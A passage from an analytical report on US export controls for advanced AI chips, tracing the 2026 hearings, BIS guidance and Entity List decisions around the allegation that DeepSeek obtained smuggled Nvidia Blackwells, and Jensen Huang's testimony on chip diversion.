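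The law caps a civil penalty at twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The flat sum matters only for sales below about $187,000, less than the price of many AI servers, so the cap for a large shipment is twice its value. A smuggling network that expects to get most of its shipments through may treat an occasional fine of that size as an ordinary cost. Under questioning, Peters suggested starting at four times the value, though he warned that harsher fines could discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes.

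He said his office's resources were "spread thin" and that violators were exploiting this. Huizenga partly blamed the Senate. The administration had asked for a 77% increase in the bureau's budget and the House had agreed, but the Senate accepted only 23%.

Kamlager-Dove blamed the administration in her opening remarks (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She noted that BIS had only 11 export control officers checking buyers overseas, and her bill would add more. But she argued that money would not repair the damage done by imposing controls temporarily to gain leverage in trade talks. She also said BIS had "gutted" the office that coordinated with foreign governments, stopped helping other countries prosecute diversion, and cancelled the yearly conference where it taught exporters the rules.

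Those complaints are relevant if chips reached DeepSeek through third countries, because American officers cannot inspect a warehouse in Malaysia without local help. But her opening remarks did not mention DeepSeek, and she offered no evidence that any particular shipment had got through because of these cuts.

### Mast's call for a complete ban

On 19 March the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. The next day Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Axios that "no American AI chips" should go to China, and that H200s, Blackwells and any other chips that might help China win "can never have Chinese end users" (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*).

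In January Mast had defended the safeguards in the H200 rule, which make sense only if some Chinese customers are acceptable. His position in March ruled out all Chinese customers. He also said that Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek worked for the Chinese military and looked for "every chance to lie, cheat or steal" to get American technology. Washington cleared Alibaba and Tencent, among other companies, to buy H200s.

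Axios reported that Mast also pointed to an incident the previous month in which China had smuggled in Blackwell chips. He was almost certainly referring to the DeepSeek allegation. An unnamed official had claimed that DeepSeek used the chips, and within four weeks Mast, a committee chairman, was describing this as an established case of smuggling.

Nvidia told Axios in a statement about the Super Micro case that strict compliance was a top priority, that it provided no service or support for diverted systems, and that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective". The last claim is hard to reconcile with Peters's testimony that smugglers were taking advantage of his small staff. Refusing support does hinder smugglers, since large clusters need spare parts and software updates, but a buyer with good engineers could manage without Nvidia's help.

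### The Select Committee's April report

The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on 16 April called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" and released a report the same morning. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, had already cited DeepSeek in letters to the Commerce Department about the H200, and this time he asked Congress for new laws.

Moolenaar began with the Super Micro case. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from real servers, then stuck them on fakes so that American enforcement officers would think the chips were still in Southeast Asia. The alleged scheme differed from the sham data centres that Nvidia had called "far-fetched" in December, but both relied on showing inspectors a convincing installation while the real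 equipment went to China. This makes the method described by The Information's sources considerably more plausible. Neither Moolenaar nor the committee's report linked those servers to DeepSeek.

Moolenaar estimated that China had illegally obtained between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand chips. Several thousand Blackwells at DeepSeek would be a small part of even the lowest estimate. He also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This shows that DeepSeek had a motive to get around the controls, but not that it did so.

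The House Select Committee on China devoted one paragraph of its report to the Blackwell allegation. It wrote cautiously that recent reporting "suggests" restricted chips "may already be operating" inside leading Chinese laboratories. It cited The Information's December story, Reuters' February story and an April Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the data centre in Inner Mongolia.

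The hiring report was the only new information, and it is evidence that the data centre exists but not of which chips it held. The committee had obtained internal Nvidia documents for Moolenaar's January letter, but it cited none about Blackwells. It may have had none, which would be expected if the chips reached DeepSeek without Nvidia's knowledge.

The committee quoted its source less carefully. It wrote that the official had "confirmed the chip use" and quoted the official as saying the chips were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia." In Reuters' story, those are the reporters' words, summarizing what the official told them. The committee's report therefore makes the official seem to have spoken more precisely on the record than Reuters showed.

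The report's examples of Chinese companies legally using American chips abroad are more useful for judging the allegation. The committee cited reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Blackwell B200s in Malaysia, several times what DeepSeek allegedly had, and that Alibaba was training its latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Because Chinese companies can legally use so many Blackwells outside China, the official's claim about Inner Mongolia is crucial to the accusation.

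The committee's many recommendations included passing the Chip Security Act and raising the penalties for export violations. It also wanted Congress to direct BIS to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for the Entity List. That recommendation appears in the report's discussion of distillation, not smuggling. The committee evidently thought BIS had a better basis for acting on the distillation evidence, which came from named companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, than on the Blackwell allegation.

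### The May guidance and the disputed gap

On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed another way Chinese companies could obtain Blackwells, through subsidiaries outside China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is located. The same applies to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

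BIS presented this as a clarification of an existing requirement. Its reasoning depends on a sequence of earlier rules:

1. In November 2023 BIS first required a licence for sales to overseas companies with Chinese parents.
2. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new system of worldwide licensing.
3. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the Diffusion Rule.

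Exporters then wanted to know whether the older requirement had lapsed along with the system that now contained it. BIS answered that the requirement had not lapsed, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy had never covered it.

Some officials were evidently less sure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that administration officials worried Chinese companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally, without a licence, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If they were right, the gap opened with the May 2025 announcement and lasted about a year.

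If BIS is right, anyone who sold Blackwells to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law. If the worried officials are right, the sales were lawful and the government created the gap itself. BIS has the better argument from the text of the rules, since an announcement about "new" requirements would not naturally cover an old one. But companies asked the question because the rules were unclear in practice. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accepts that the original requirement was still in force but also credits the guidance with removing an "ambiguity". A company accused of a violation during that year would probably argue that BIS had not given it fair notice.

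Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, used both descriptions. According to the committee, he said on 2 June that the administration was "right to close this loophole" because any Chinese company abroad is still subject to China's national security laws. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, he instead thanked Kessler for helping to "clarify guidance". He also urged BIS to enforce its existing rules better, particularly by ensuring chipmakers vet their customers properly.

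The guidance did not mention DeepSeek. If the company had bought Blackwells through a foreign subsidiary and trained its model abroad, the legality of the sale would depend on which interpretation was correct. Neither interpretation would help DeepSeek if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, because sending them into China required a licence under both.

BIS also made an allowance for chips already delivered. "Until further notice", the guidance does not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise comply with the export rules to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* pointed out that this covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS did not explain the allowance. The allowance would have avoided sudden shutdowns at data centres in friendly countries, where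 some operators may have bought or hosted the chips in good faith, but it also let Chinese companies keep computing power that BIS believed they had needed a licence to buy.

### Warren's letter to Nvidia's audit committee

The day after BIS issued the guidance, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Nvidia's board what it knew about diversion. Her letter is on the committee's website, but only she signed it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She addressed it to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's audit committee, which oversees legal and financial risks.

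Warren contrasted the recent smuggling prosecutions with public statements by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. She quoted him as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". For the first statement she cited Bloomberg items from May and November 2025. Bloomberg published the second on 20 November, the day the Justice Department announced arrests for smuggling Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

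She asked four questions:

- Does the audit committee agree that the diversion of Nvidia products worth billions of dollars is a material legal or regulatory risk?
- Has it evaluated Nvidia's compliance, customer checks and monitoring of products after sale since the Super Micro indictment?
- Has it arranged an independent evaluation, for example by outside auditors?
- What records has it received to support executives' claims that there is "no evidence" of diversion?

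The last question, about what Nvidia had done to find out, is the most searching, because a company that has never looked can truthfully say it has no evidence. Warren explained that, under BIS's guidance, an exporter that goes ahead despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it knew about the violation, and that deliberately ignoring bad news can make the penalty worse.

Some of her evidence was weaker. She cited Culper Research's claim that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, partly through illegal diversion. Culper is a short seller, which makes money when a company's share price falls. The size of the Super Micro case is also uncertain. Moolenaar put it at $2.5 billion and Warren at $510 million in diverted servers.

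Warren's letter concerned cases with indictments or named companies, for which Nvidia's directors could reasonably be expected to have asked for records. She did not mention DeepSeek or Blackwell, although Huizenga and the Select Committee had made the DeepSeek allegation prominent by then. She requested an answer by 18 June, but Nvidia does not seem to have published one.

### The decision not to list DeepSeek

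On 17 June Reuters reported in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* that a US interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT (a Chinese memory-chip maker) and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had then held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Officials from several departments had already approved adding DeepSeek to the list when the Select Committee recommended in April that BIS evaluate the company for it. The listing was held up for political reasons, not for lack of evidence.

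Neither the administration nor Reuters' sources appear to have made the panel's reasons public. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) gives the best indication, reporting that a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks* (2026) also cites attempts to gain illicit access to American AI technology.

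Neither of these reported grounds mentions Blackwell chips. "American AI technology" could include chips as well as models, so the panel may have considered some evidence of chip smuggling. But it acted in 2025, and The Information did not publish its story until 10 December that year. So neither the panel's approval nor the decision to hold off is evidence of whether the government had confirmed the Blackwell allegation or doubted it.

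The administration waited because adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List during a trade truce would have given Beijing a reason to retaliate. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and as part of it Washington suspended for one year a rule extending the list to companies' affiliates. The administration could also argue that listing DeepSeek would not affect the company's access to Blackwells.

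Listing DeepSeek would, however, have ended its chance of buying H200s. American suppliers would also have needed a licence to sell it weaker Nvidia chips such as the L20, which the Select Committee noted Chinese companies could buy freely. Because the administration held off listing the company, both options remained legally open to it.

The delay also affected far more than DeepSeek. According to a version of the Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026), the government had added nothing to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade. One source said that companies officials had already flagged but not listed had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. David Feith, a former Trump official, described a wider pattern of "policy and enforcement drift" that summer. In *AI American Dream*, he acknowledged that the administration's stated policy was still to keep Blackwells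 out of China, but argued that the American advantage in computing power would last only if the government preserved it.

### Kessler's testimony in July

On 14 July, nearly five months after the allegation, Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bureau's budget for the 2027 fiscal year. He did not mention DeepSeek or Blackwell in his written statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

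He made the administration's best case that enforcement had improved. BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, he said, and administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's. He argued that many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business" before Trump returned to office.

These totals reveal little about chip smuggling, because the three settlements Kessler named concerned other products: $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million in a Bosch case involving microelectronics and car software. Unlike these large companies, smugglers who work through shell companies usually have neither the money to pay heavy fines nor a reputation to protect, so BIS depends on criminal prosecutions to deter them. Kessler's only example involving AI servers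 was an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme in Southeast Asia.

He also told the committee that his officers had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would roughly double the unit's staff.

| | 2025 fiscal year | 2026 fiscal year | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
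| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | Not given | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $191 million | About $235 million | $450 million |

(Peters gave the 2025 enforcement figure and Kessler the later ones. The figures for the whole bureau come from IANS and from Legis1's report on the July hearing. Kamlager-Dove's figure of 11 overseas officers in February probably used a narrower definition.)

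A staff shortage is a credible reason for the department's silence about DeepSeek. In December, CBS News reported another possible reason for weak enforcement. Unnamed sources alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Both explanations could be true. Nothing reported so far indicates that a DeepSeek investigation was among those impeded.

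Members of both parties pressed Kessler on whether the administration was putting trade diplomacy first. According to Legis1, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to using export controls as bargaining chips, and other members complained about the frozen Entity List. Young Kim, a California Republican, asked about Chinese companies that might obtain American-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries (Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026)).

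Kessler also disclosed that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China. In February, Peters had said it had not yet done so. Kessler called the quantity very small, although BIS had by then approved licences worth roughly $10 billion. The administration held that a few licensed sales posed no great risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies disagreed in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), pointing out that Kessler had not disclosed the number and had left open approving more.

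Huizenga raised Blackwells again, this time to question a decision by his own party's administration. He asked about the allowance in the May guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or other loopholes. His concern about loopholes was justified, because the allowance protects data centres that bought chips during the disputed year, but his concern about smuggled chips is less clearly justified. The allowance covers only genuine operators who otherwise follow the export rules, and BIS wrote that they need not stop using their chips "because of this guidance", which leaves other rules in force. A company that had knowingly brought smuggled Blackwells into Inner Mongolia would struggle to meet those conditions.

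## Nvidia's change of position, November and December 2026

Nvidia did not publicly answer the Blackwell allegation in February. During one week in December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about smuggling under oath, first from House members in private and then from senators in public. By the end of that week, he had said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

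The questioning was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that is under investigation for smuggling chips to China and denies wrongdoing, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Jensen Huang had an undisclosed affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies those links. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*.

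Huang resigned on 23 November, and the board had reinstated him by the time he testified on 1 December. He told the House that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board that Huang's return would pose no national security risk. The administration enforces export controls on Nvidia's chips, and Megaspeed was still under investigation when Vance made the offer.

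### The House interview of 1 December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours. In his opening statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. According to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026), he added in his written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

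According to NPR, Huang testified that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, but that he had learned of this only afterwards and did not know the reason. Nvidia may have had a reason unrelated to smuggling, such as unpaid bills. But if its compliance staff had suspected diversion, Huang's statement about Megaspeed would be true only because nobody had told him.

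That evening Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) described the same testimony more cautiously, saying that Huang had seen reports of chip smuggling, "did not deny it", and called smuggling a "complex problem". The heading above this passage, "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists", was much stronger.

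Not denying a report is weaker than agreeing with it, because someone with no information of their own could also decline to deny it. Meeks may have been describing a different answer from the one in the Republican summary, or giving his own interpretation of the same answer.

On 4 December the committees released the 253-page transcript, each with its own list of highlights. In *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Huang refused to repeat his earlier denials and then "finally stops admits there is evidence of AI chip smuggling". The wording suggests an incomplete edit from "stops denying" to "admits". In *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP says only that Huang admitted a need to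 combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules.

| Account of the House interview | What it attributes to Huang |
|---|---|
| Meeks, 1 December | Some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China |
| Republican summary, 1 December | He had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it |
| Foreign Affairs highlights, 4 December | He stopped repeating his denials and admitted there was evidence |
| Select Committee highlights, 4 December | There is a need to combat smuggling |

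Huang's words, which NPR quoted from the transcript, fit all four accounts. He said that other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which go to data centres and cloud providers, and that along the way there are "too many points of leakages". He places the problem with Nvidia's customers and their customers, and assumes that chips do leak.

*Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) said that Huang had admitted his company "had smuggled" its chips into China, a claim that appears in no lawmaker's published account. *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026) was more careful, attributing the admission to Meeks and noting that Huang did not appear to have given many details.

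### How Moolenaar and Mast interpreted the testimony

John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, were more interested in how much Huang said he did not know than in the admission. "His national security credibility has taken a serious hit," Moolenaar told reporters after the interview, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026). When the transcript came out, the two chairmen accused Huang of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security". By the committee's count, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

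Wilful blindness can count as knowledge in export law, but the chairmen used the phrase to describe Huang's general attitude and did not tie it to a particular shipment. To prove wilful blindness in the legal sense, prosecutors would need evidence that Nvidia had warning signs about a specific buyer and chose not to investigate.

The chairmen's summary also made Huang seem slightly less informed than he was. It listed Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed among the facts he did not know or recall, although he said it was a few billion dollars. The criticism was fairer on other points. The committee said he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made on the company. He also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and that he would defer to the US government on military uses.

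Huang repeatedly referred questions about export compliance to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and one of the two recipients of Senator Elizabeth Warren's June letter about diversion. The committees interviewed Teter the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), members asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", but he did not allege that it had happened. He also believed that Huang had withheld information from him, though this account comes only from the committee's summary. If he was right, he and Huang had each been relying on the other for part of what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed.

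### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang was more direct in public. He told Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is the clearest statement on smuggling from anyone at Nvidia, and it is in Huang's own words rather than a lawmaker's summary.

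In his opening statement he said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This statement would still be true if Nvidia had sold chips to a smuggler without suspecting it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026), a news-agency story published before the hearing, left the condition about belief out of its headline.

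Nvidia had presented its location software, Fleet Intelligence, as a monitoring tool, but Huang told senators that the company had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it, which limits its use against anyone who intends to divert chips. He also said Nvidia had created new positions to oversee compliance and national security.

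Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was "a real problem for the world, for us". In January Nvidia had argued that America should want it to compete for "vetted and approved" commercial customers in China. Nvidia's vetting of buyers gives limited protection if it often cannot identify who uses its chips.

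Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws" and its new safeguards. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The official's statement helps Nvidia's case that it did not break the law, but it has little bearing on whether the company's chips reached China.

### Whether Huang's statements conflict

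Deccan Chronicle wrote that Huang appeared to contradict what he had told the House two days earlier. Little of that contradiction holds up, because none of his statements that week rules out another. Smugglers could have moved Nvidia chips to China even if Megaspeed did not, and Nvidia could have sold those chips to buyers it trusted.

Huang's position conflicts with his public statement in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". American prosecutors announced smuggling arrests and guilty pleas in November and December of that year, and Nvidia still went on to call one reported smuggling method "far-fetched", which weakens any argument that the evidence came later. The House committees asked Huang several times whether he stood by the 2025 statement. He would not answer and pointed instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures.

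Warren went further at the Senate hearing, saying Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false, so the charge depends on what Nvidia knew in 2025. Lawmakers from both parties want the records that could settle this. A Republican senator has demanded letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A specific warning before a sale would seriously weaken Huang's defence that Nvidia did not know.

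Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. His committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its investigation into Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, and that it was delaying its quarterly filings. It did not say that these weaknesses had allowed chips to reach China.

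### DeepSeek's absence from the published highlights

DeepSeek does not appear in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's list of 13 points, in the Select Committee on the CCP's descriptions of its six excerpts, or in the passages quoted from Huang's Senate testimony and Nvidia's statement afterwards. A question about DeepSeek could still appear somewhere in the 253 pages of testimony or in the rest of the Senate hearing. But if Huang had confirmed or denied that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, the two chairmen would almost certainly have highlighted it. Moolenaar had been writing to the Commerce Department about DeepSeek for a year.

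The part of the highlights closest to the DeepSeek allegation is the committee's summary of an exchange of about a page and a half. According to the summary, Huang did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwells. This concerns Nvidia's conduct, not DeepSeek's, and "China" could mean any Chinese developer. Even if he had said yes, that would not have established smuggling, because Nvidia's engineers could have been helping a Chinese company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia. Still, Nvidia had said in March that it provided no support for diverted systems, but its chief executive could not say whether it was helping Chinese developers use its restricted chips.

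According to the same list, Huang also told the House that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America. At the Senate hearing, he argued that Nvidia should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government allows it. The two positions are compatible if he counts Blackwell, which already has a successor in Rubin, as an older generation.

### What an admission of diversion shows about DeepSeek

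Huang's testimony supports the first of the three claims in the allegation, that Nvidia chips reached China illegally, but adds little new evidence for it. The Justice Department had already won guilty pleas in one smuggling case, and David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, had told the House in February that smuggling was happening. Huang may have relied on the same public cases, since he told the House he had seen reports.

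Huang's testimony matters more because people who doubted the Blackwell allegation could previously cite Nvidia's own scepticism about smuggling. He described computers leaking out after Nvidia's customers had installed or resold them, which is broadly the route that The Information's sources described in December 2025. He did not say that anyone had built sham data centres to deceive Nvidia, which was the specific method the company had disputed.

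He did not address the other two claims. In the quoted passages, he did not say which generation of chip was being smuggled, how many had gone, or who had received them. Alan Hao Hsu admitted belonging to a network that moved Hopper chips, and a witness thinking only of that case could truthfully say "I do believe that computers are being smuggled."

One large customer could plausibly supply a cluster like the one alleged at DeepSeek by diverting a small share of its chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, 5,000 Blackwells would cost $200 million, a tenth or less of the "a few billion dollars" in business Nvidia did with Megaspeed. This is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to DeepSeek, and neither committee's published summary connects the two companies.

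### The Blackwell chips at a site tied to Alice Huang

The Business Times linked its account of the House interview to an article about Blackwell chips turning up at a Chinese site tied to Alice Huang. If that article is right, it is stronger evidence than Huang's testimony on one point, because it specifically concerns Blackwells, which Washington had never licensed for sale to China.

The discovery would not show that DeepSeek had any of them. The US official said DeepSeek's chips were at its own data centre, probably in Inner Mongolia. Investigators would need evidence that DeepSeek used the site, such as a lease, payment records or network logs. They would then need more evidence, such as training records, to show that it had trained this model there.

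A link to Alice Huang does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. She is a former executive of the company, and her husband reportedly has significant ties to the Chinese government, so the equipment could have come through a different business. Serial numbers might identify the supplier, if the labels are genuine and Nvidia or its server makers can match them to a sale. A match to Megaspeed's orders would contradict what Jensen Huang told the House about the company, although he could still say he had not known.

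### The November rule on overseas data centres

By the time Huang testified, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had acted on another way for Chinese developers to use Blackwells, which was to rent them abroad. Scott said in his opening statement that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely, in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A developer sends its data and programs to a rented cluster and downloads the finished model, so no chip has to enter China.

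BIS's May guidance had covered chips sold to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The November rule, with its threshold of 12 million TPP, can apply to any data centre that serves Chinese customers, even one with no Chinese owner. BIS can therefore control the rental business by stopping chip exports instead of trying to police each customer's connection.

The threshold is low for a company training a leading model. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them would reach the threshold. Will DePue, who found traces of Blackwell hardware in V4, estimated that DeepSeek would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells to train V4-Pro, at least six times the threshold. His lowest estimate, 750 chips, is still more than double it. Smaller Chinese customers could keep renting a few hundred chips without triggering the requirement.

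BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency adopt binding requirements without first collecting public comments and revise those requirements later. Lawyers consider BIS's assertions about earlier rentals contestable, so an operator accused over those rentals would have grounds to dispute the accusation.

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells rented abroad, it did so months before the November rule and could argue that this was lawful. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, as the official thought likely, the rule is irrelevant because it covers remote use of chips abroad.
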